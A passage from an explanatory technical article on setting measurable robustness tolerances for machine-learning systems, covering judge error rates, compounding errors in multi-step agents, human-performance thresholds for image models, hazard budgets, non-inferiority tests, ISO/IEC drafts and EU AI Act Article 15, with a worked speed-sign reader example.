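$$r = s\,v + f\,(1 - v).$$

If an agent commits violations in $v = 1\%$ of runs, and the judge catches $s = 90\%$ of them but wrongly flags $f = 3\%$ of the other runs, the judge reports violations in 3.9% of runs. About three quarters of these reports are false alarms. If degraded inputs double the true rate to 2%, the reported rate rises by only about a fifth, to 4.7%.

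If people check a sample of the transcripts, testers can estimate $s$ and $f$ and solve for the true rate:

$$v = \frac{r - f}{s - f}.$$

Measuring the judge's error rates on degraded inputs requires a separate sample, because garbled text can confuse the judge as well as the agent. If the judge's false alarms rose from 3% to 5% on these transcripts, the reported rate would rise from 3.9% to 5.9% even if the agent's behaviour did not change.

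To check a requirement on misheard speech, the judge also needs the words that the customer actually said. If it sees only the transcript with "thirtieth", it will approve a booking for the thirtieth even if the customer said a different date.

The scale can introduce a further error. In the Princeton tests, the judge's instructions describe severity scores of 6 to 8 out of 10 as "high", such as for exposing personal data, but the harm formula counts the same scores as medium, with half the weight. Anyone who sets a tolerance on such a score needs to know how the testers converted the judge's numbers.

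### Errors over many steps

An agent that needs many steps has many chances to fail. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the task, then the probability that a task of $n$ steps succeeds is

$$p^n.$$

An agent that is 99% reliable at each step completes $0.99^{50} = 60.5\%$ of 50-step tasks. If degraded inputs lower the reliability of each step to 98%, it completes 36.4%. A tester who measured single steps would report a robustness ratio of 0.99, while the ratio for the whole task is 0.60. A tolerance for an agent should therefore apply to complete tasks of the length the agent will have to handle.

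The formula underestimates how many tasks the agent completes if the agent can correct its errors. Suppose it notices and repairs 80% of them before they do harm. The chance of an uncorrected error per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the agent completes $0.998^{50} = 90.5\%$ of tasks. Correction works well for a failed search, which the agent can repeat, but not for an email sent to the wrong customer. Degradation can also make correction harder, for instance if the agent checks its work with the same faulty tool that caused the error.

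The failures of an agent's steps are often not independent. Suppose a task has 50 steps and each step fails in 1% of tasks. If the failures all have the same cause, such as a misheard date that spoils every step, they occur in the same 1% of tasks and the agent completes the other 99%. If no two failures ever occur in the same task, the agent completes only 50%. A per-step reliability of 99% is therefore compatible with any success rate from 50% to 99%, and the actual rate can only be found by testing whole tasks.

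When errors share a cause, long tasks are safer than the formula suggests, but backups are less effective. Suppose an agent makes an error in 10% of tasks, and a second agent that checks its work misses 10% of errors. If the two fail independently, 1% of tasks end with an undetected error. But if both rely on the same outdated document, the check may catch nothing, leaving the rate at 10%. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, and for this reason they warn against multiplying the reliabilities of the parts. Like the operator who takes over from the hazard sensor, a checker needs its own source of information, such as the original recording or a confirmation from the customer.

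## Setting the tolerance: human performance, risk, standards and law

A contract can set any tolerance, whether 0.5% or 5%, so the choice of number needs a reason. That reason can be based on how well people cope with the same degradation, how much harm the errors would do, or what errors users already accept from an existing system.

### What people can still see

A perception system often does a job that a person used to do, so a buyer can reasonably expect it to cope with any change in its input that doesn't affect human perception. Hu, Salay and colleagues, in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, proposed using this expectation to set limits on degradation. Developers choose an alteration, such as added noise, and search for the strongest version that leaves human perception unaffected. They also state whether each output should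 stay the same or change with the image. If an object shifts to the left, its label should stay the same, but the box around it should shift too.

The search used a formula that predicts when people notice noise. For one street photograph, the formula predicted that Gaussian noise would be invisible below a variance of 0.067. At a variance of only 0.001, the object detector YOLO v4 mistook a sign for a traffic light. The limit of 0.067 is doubtful, however. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, that variance means a standard deviation of 26% of the full range. Anyone would notice this much noise, which lies between severity levels 4 and 5 in the measurements by Becker and colleagues.

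*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* reports experiments with about 2,000 human participants. The researchers started from a checklist of 1,470 hazards for computer vision and kept the 954 that concern the picture. Of 50 image alterations in two software libraries, 45 matched an entry on this list, and 31 of those could vary continuously. Several of the 31 represented the same hazard, so the researchers tested eight.

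They measured all eight on one scale of visual change, because the same setting can affect two pictures differently. Brightening a dark picture may help, for example, while brightening a pale one hides the object. The scale uses visual information fidelity (VIF), a formula that estimates the quality of an altered picture as people perceive it, with 1 for a perfect copy:

$$\Delta_v = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the change is invisible or improves the picture,} \\ 1 - \text{VIF} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

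One brightened photograph of a car scored 0.507, and a heavily blurred version of the same photograph scored 0.985.

Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and had to choose "car" or "not car". For each alteration, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of original and altered photographs from ImageNet. Five people judged each picture, giving 80,000 answers in total, and nobody saw two versions of the same picture. The researchers sorted the pairs by amount of visual change and looked for the points at which people's accuracy (for correctness preservation) and the share of answers that stayed the same (for prediction preservation) fell significantly. They repeated the experiment with four of the alterations on the small pictures of CIFAR-10.

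| Alteration | ImageNet, correctness | ImageNet, predictions | CIFAR-10, correctness | CIFAR-10, predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Red, green and blue values | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |
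| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |

(The paper's text gives 0.8 and 0.86 for brightness, but its table gives 0.87 for both.) A system that recognises cars must therefore be as accurate as on the original images when frost causes a visual change of up to 0.84, and must give the same answers as on the originals up to 0.91. For contrast on ImageNet, people began to change their answers at 0.28, but their accuracy did not fall until 0.77. Between those levels, wrong answers that happened to become right presumably offset the new errors.

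Random subsets with 60% of the pictures gave much the same results, so the limits carry over to other pictures from the same collection. But the limits differ between collections (0.84 and 0.61 for frost), so a carmaker would need a new experiment with road signs and dirt. It wouldn't need to be large, since 5,000 viewings of 200 milliseconds for each alteration add up to less than 17 minutes of viewing time.

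### How thirteen models did

To check a model, the researchers draw 200 batches of 50 pictures at random, with replacement, and alter each picture within the human limit. They estimate the average drop in accuracy and its uncertainty from these batches, a technique called the bootstrap. A model passes only if they can be 95% confident that the drop is zero or less. For ResNet-50 under Gaussian noise, the estimated drop was 0.45 percentage points with a standard deviation of 0.61. The upper limit is

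$$0.45 + 1.645 \times 0.61 = 1.45 \text{ points},$$

so ResNet-50 failed.

None of the 13 models passed. The six ImageNet models lost between 0.1 and 0.5 points of accuracy, and the seven CIFAR-10 models lost between 0.8 and 8 points. Several ImageNet models kept slightly more of their answers than the target required, but the margin was too small to give 95% confidence that they met it. All accuracies were high because telling cars from other things is easy.

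Checking predictions as well as correctness revealed a weakness that accuracy had missed. One CIFAR-10 model came second of seven on JPEG-compressed pictures, both in an existing benchmark and by its drop in accuracy, but it kept only 93.7% of its answers against a target of 99.9%, the worst result of the seven. The paper also states that another model, RLAT, ranks at the bottom for every alteration, but in its table RLAT is fifth for JPEG compression by accuracy and first by predictions.

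### Too lax in some ways and too strict in others

The human limit is the point at which the experiment detects a drop in people's performance, but the drop may start earlier. Suppose people recognise 95% of the originals, and each step on the scale of visual change has 250 independent answers. The test then finds a significant drop only if at least 19 answers (7.6%) are wrong. If people's true accuracy has fallen to 93%, the test will miss the drop about 60% of the time. With 1,000 answers per step, it would miss it about 20% of the time. A smaller experiment is less able to detect a drop, so it tends to produce a higher limit and therefore a stricter requirement for the machine.

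The check on the machine has the opposite problem. A model passes only if the data show that its accuracy has not dropped at all, so a model with exactly the same accuracy on altered and original pictures would pass only about 5% of the time. To pass reliably, a model has to do better on the altered pictures than on the originals.

A short viewing time can make the limit too lax, because a driver can look at a sign for several seconds and may recognise it under far more dirt than someone who sees it for a fifth of a second. The requirement also compares each machine with its own accuracy on clean inputs, so if people get 95% right, a machine that falls from 99.9% to 99.5% fails although it is still more accurate than people, while one that stays at 60% passes.

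Human performance is more useful for deciding which degradations to include than for deciding how many errors to accept. If nearly everyone can read a sign through a certain film of salt, the requirement for a sign-reading system should cover that film. How often the system may fail under those conditions depends on the consequences of a failure.

### From a hazard budget to a failure rate

A hazard budget is the highest rate of harmful events that a carmaker is willing to accept from one cause. Let $B$ be this budget per hour of driving, $r$ the number of degraded readings per hour, and $h$ the probability that a misreading causes harm. The permitted failure probability per degraded reading is then

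$$p \le \frac{B}{r\,h}.$$

Suppose the budget for misreadings through a dirty lens is one crash in 10 million hours, the car passes 20 signs an hour, and the lens is dirty a tenth of the time. That makes two dirty readings an hour. If one misreading in 100,000 leads to a crash, because drivers usually see the sign themselves, the limit is

$$p \le \frac{10^{-7}}{2 \times 10^{-5}} = 0.5\%.$$

If the car set its own speed from the sign, one misreading in 1,000 might lead to a crash. The tolerance would then fall to 0.005%, even with the same camera, dirt and software. If the lens is dirty 31% of the time in winter, as in the earlier example, there are 6.2 dirty readings an hour. The limit is then 0.16% if the budget has to hold in the winter months as well as over the year.

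The calculation can also justify the weights for different errors. Suppose a limit that is too low leads to a crash only a fifth as often as one that is too high. The budget then requires

$$p_{\text{high}} + 0.2\,p_{\text{low}} \le 0.5\%,$$

which gives the same ratio of 5 to 1 as the penalties chosen for the running example.

The weak point is $h$, which the carmaker has to estimate from accident data, simulations or expert opinion. If the estimate is ten times too low, the protection will also be ten times too low. A sensible carmaker would calculate the tolerance for a range of values of $h$ and use a strict one.

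The budget itself may come from a standard. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in continuous use | Probability of failure when needed, for functions in occasional use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1% to 10% |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% to 1% |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.01% to 0.1% |
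| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 0.001% to 0.01% |

These figures limit dangerous failures, not accidents. Engineers already account for how often a failure would lead to harm when they choose the level, so they shouldn't divide by $h$ again. With two dirty readings an hour, even the most lenient figure for continuous use, 10⁻⁵ per hour, would allow only one dangerous misreading in 200,000. The figures also suit software less well than hardware that wears out at random. A network that misreads a certain mud pattern will misread it every time, and IEC 61508 deals with such faults mainly by prescribing how engineers develop and check the software.

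### A budget followed down to a network

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces a hazard budget from a whole car down to one neural network. The car keeps itself centred in its lane on an American highway at 31 metres per second, and the network finds the lane markings in the camera picture.

| Level | Requirement |
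|---|---|
| Car | Probability of leaving the safe area below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | Sideways position wrong by more than 0.66 m for at most 143 frames in a row, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour; no guessing of missing markings from earlier frames for more than 0.94 seconds |
| Network | Accuracy of at least 88.9%, recall above 91.0%, precision above 99.5%, mean squared position error below 0.66 m |

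Recall is the share of real markings that the network finds, and precision is the share of reported markings that are real. The paper uses a template at the level between perception and the trained network, with fields for the context, a condition, a metric, a limit, the number of inputs, the probability of failure and the confidence. Including the number of inputs is useful because a car can tolerate one bad frame but not a second and a half of bad frames.

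The requirements are easy to trace from one level to the next, but the lowest-level numbers don't follow from the highest-level ones. The probability of failing on 143 frames in a row has to stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. If frames failed independently, the network could fail on 86% of them, since $0.862^{143}$ is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. That limit is absurd, because successive frames show almost the same road and tend to fail together. The paper therefore assumes that the failure probability grows by a factor of 1.05 after each failed frame, and gets a limit of 2.7% per frame, or an accuracy of 97.3%.

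The paper leaves the full derivation to a later publication, but one gets 2.7% as the first of 143 probabilities, each 1.05 times the one before, whose product equals the failure budget. From the 76th frame on, these supposed probabilities exceed 1, and the last is about 28. Capping them at 1 raises the limit to about 24% per frame. If every failure lasted for 143 frames, the limit would be 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. The same budget can therefore permit very different failure rates, depending on how failures cluster.

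The final requirement sets accuracy at 88.9% rather than 97.3%, which permits four times as many errors. According to the paper, the lower figure reflects other safeguards in the car and the results of offline tests, but the paper shows no calculation. The limits on recall and precision still use the 2.7% error rate. The limit on position error is a mean squared error, which is in square metres, so a limit of 0.66 m² allows a typical error of 0.81 m, more than the 0.66 m that the perception requirement permits.

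Carmakers can avoid most of these assumptions by limiting how often the network may be wrong for more than 143 frames in a row, which is the event that matters, instead of deriving an accuracy per frame. Testers could count such runs on recorded drives. They would need very long recordings to confirm a rate near 10⁻⁸ per hour, so carmakers would still have to rely partly on other safeguards.

For robustness, the paper divides the domain of use into parts, such as driving in sun and driving in rain, and applies the performance limits in each part. Developers add parts until they have covered every condition that affects the network. Using the same limits in every part is stricter than allowing performance to drop in rain. It also fits the hazard budget better, because a lane departure is no less dangerous on a wet road. According to the paper, probability does not help with failures that a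 particular input always triggers, so developers have to find and remove these before release.

### Not much worse than an existing system

If drivers have used a sign reader for years without complaint, a carmaker may ask only that its successor be no worse. No test can prove that two error rates are equal, but a test can show that the new rate exceeds the old one by less than a stated margin $\delta$. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test and use it to compare new drugs with established ones. With $\hat p$ for the measured error rates and SE for the standard error of their difference, the new reader passes if

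$$(\hat p_{\text{new}} - \hat p_{\text{old}}) + 1.645 \cdot \text{SE} < \delta.$$

Suppose the margin is 2 percentage points, and both readers get the same 2,000 dirty pictures, each with a different sign and dirt pattern:

| | New reader right | New reader wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old reader right | 1,750 | 50 |
| Old reader wrong | 40 | 160 |

The old reader is wrong on 200 pictures (10%) and the new one on 210 (10.5%). Only the 90 pictures on which just one of them is wrong affect the difference, and its standard error is

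$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{2000}\sqrt{50 + 40 - \frac{(50-40)^2}{2000}} = 0.47\%.$$

The upper limit on the difference is 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.47 = 1.3 points, so the new reader passes. This result depends on testing both readers on the same pictures. If each had read a separate set of 2,000 pictures and their error rates had stayed the same, the upper limit would be 2.1 points, and the new reader would fail.

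An ordinary significance test can't replace a non-inferiority test. With 100 pictures for each reader, the difference between 10 errors by the old one and 15 by the new one would not be significant. A supplier might then report that the readers perform equally well, even though the upper limit on the difference is 12.7 points. In a non-inferiority test, too little data makes the supplier less likely to pass. The margin also solves the problem with the check on the 13 image models. ResNet-50 would pass under noise with a margin of 1.5 points, because its upper limit is 1.45 points, and a model with no drop would pass nearly every time if the test were large enough.

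The carmaker has to choose the margin before the test and should base it on the harm that extra errors would cause. In the hazard budget above, two extra misreadings per 100 dirty signs would add 2 × 0.02 × 10⁻⁵ = 4 × 10⁻⁷ crashes an hour, four times the whole budget. The old reader's error rate of 10% already exceeds the budget by a factor of 20. Drivers may be used to a system that is not safe enough, and comparing a new reader with it will not reveal this.

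Performance can also decline gradually when each version is compared only with the previous one. If each of five successive versions is 1.5 points worse than the one before, the fifth is 7.5 points worse than the original, although each may have passed a test that allowed a 2-point drop. Comparing every version with the same reference version, or setting an absolute limit on the error rate, prevents this.

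### Standards that require a number but don't supply one

The draft ISO/IEC standard on statistical robustness tests, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), requires developers to set their thresholds before the assessment and justify them in writing. A threshold can limit the drop in performance, the share of failed tests or the probability of a violation. Developers must base each threshold on the task, the domain, the use case, existing knowledge and good practice. The draft sets no numerical thresholds itself. It recommends using the results of two other methods only to compare networks. These methods measure how far apart the classes are and how curved the network's output is.

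Setting the threshold beforehand prevents a supplier from testing first and then declaring whatever the system achieved to be good enough. However, the draft ISO/IEC standard requires developers who set no threshold at the start of a project to set one during development, "considering a baseline performance evaluation". If the baseline is their own system, they can still choose a threshold that it will meet. Requiring them to justify the threshold independently of the system's results, for example with a hazard budget, would prevent this. Voting on the draft closed on 28 April 2026, and the published standard may differ.

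After release, developers have to keep testing the system against the thresholds regularly, and more often where the risk is higher. ISO/IEC also expect them to check the thresholds again when a network moves to different hardware or uses less precise arithmetic. If the system keeps learning, they have to test each update on both old and new data.

When tests are repeated, the alarm level must allow for chance. Suppose the tolerance is 0.5% and people label 2,000 pictures degraded by dirt from customers' cars every month. A system with an error rate exactly at the tolerance would make 10 errors a month on average. An alarm set to trigger at 16 or more errors would go off by chance in about 5% of months, and at least once in 45% of years. Setting it at 20 or more would reduce the yearly figure to about 4%. If the true error rate doubled to 1%, the alarm at 20 would detect the change in the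 first month only about half the time, but within three months about 90% of the time.

A carmaker should also monitor how often lenses are dirty. If they are dirty twice as often, the crash rate doubles, even though the reader still meets its tolerance for each reading.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15(1) of the EU AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle, but the Act doesn't specify what level is appropriate. Under Article 15(4), these systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its environment. Article 15(5) covers attacks. An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

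Tamponi and colleagues criticise the Act for requiring robustness without defining it. Two providers could test the same system against different changes, measure different kinds of performance, and reach opposite conclusions about whether it complies. An authority that wanted to object would have no agreed limit to cite.

There is still a good case for leaving numbers out of the Act itself. The Act covers both systems that rank job applicants and systems in medical devices, and their degraded inputs have little in common. A failure rate that is harmless in one system could be deadly in another. Any limit that all of them could meet would be too lax for most, and lawmakers would struggle to keep up with new kinds of degradation.

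A general law can instead require providers to choose a number and disclose it. The Act partly does this in Article 13, which requires the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy and robustness that the provider has tested and the circumstances that could affect them. A hospital can then compare two products, but it still has to judge whether either is good enough.

Harmonised European standards are meant to fill in the detail, and a system that follows them is presumed to comply. The standards bodies responsible, CEN and CENELEC, missed their original deadline in 2025. If their standards let developers set the thresholds, as the ISO/IEC draft does, they will give providers a procedure without a required figure.

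Numerical tolerances are easier to set for a single product. The EU's rules on speed assistance require the system to identify the correct speed limit for 90% of the distance. The rules can be this specific because everyone involved knows what the system does and what its errors look like. Article 15 of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to the sign reader. Instead, the Act requires the Commission to take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes vehicle rules.

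### A complete requirement for the sign reader

The hazard budget above lets a carmaker replace "the sign reader shall be robust to a dirty lens" with a requirement that both sides can check. The figures for dirt and missing answers are invented, like those in the budget.

| Part | Text of the requirement |
|---|---|
| Reference | The right answer is the number on the speed-limit sign. A person reads it from a second camera, mounted next to the first behind clean glass. |
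| Measure of deviation | Each answer counts as right, too high, too low or missing. |
| Degradation model | The requirement covers salt films that let through at least 60% of the light and mud spots on up to 5% of the lens, on public roads by day and night. The tester draws severities in proportion to the distance that test cars drove at each severity during one winter. |
| Way of summing | The tester uses 3,000 pictures with salt and 3,000 with mud, each with a newly drawn sign and dirt pattern, and calculates the rates separately for salt and mud. Missing answers stay in the total. |
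| Tolerance | For salt and for mud, at most 0.4% of answers are too high, 0.5% too low and 10% missing, each with 95% confidence. The reader passes if it gives no more than 6 answers that are too high and 8 that are too low, and leaves no more than 270 signs unanswered. |

The two error limits use up the budget exactly, since 0.4% + 0.2 × 0.5% = 0.5%. Because the reader must meet them separately for salt and mud, the budget holds for any mixture of the two. The limit on missing answers sets a minimum coverage of 90% for each kind of dirt. To stay within the budget in winter too, a carmaker would have to tighten the error limits to about a third of these values.

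The permitted counts are lower than the percentages suggest (0.4% of 3,000, for example, is 12) because the test must show with 95% confidence that the true rates are within tolerance. A reader whose true rate of answers that are too high is 0.1% meets that limit about 97% of the time, but one with a rate of 0.2% meets it only about 60% of the time. The supplier therefore has to aim for a rate well below the tolerance or pay for a larger test.

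Clean lenses, heavier dirt and deliberate alterations each need their own requirements. For heavier dirt, the reader should show no number and warn the driver that the camera can't see properly. After release, the carmaker repeats the test every winter, applying the same limits to pictures from cars in use.

The reader in the running example gave 7 answers that were too high (14%) and 8 that were too low (16%) on its fifty dirty copies. Both rates are more than thirty times what the requirement permits.
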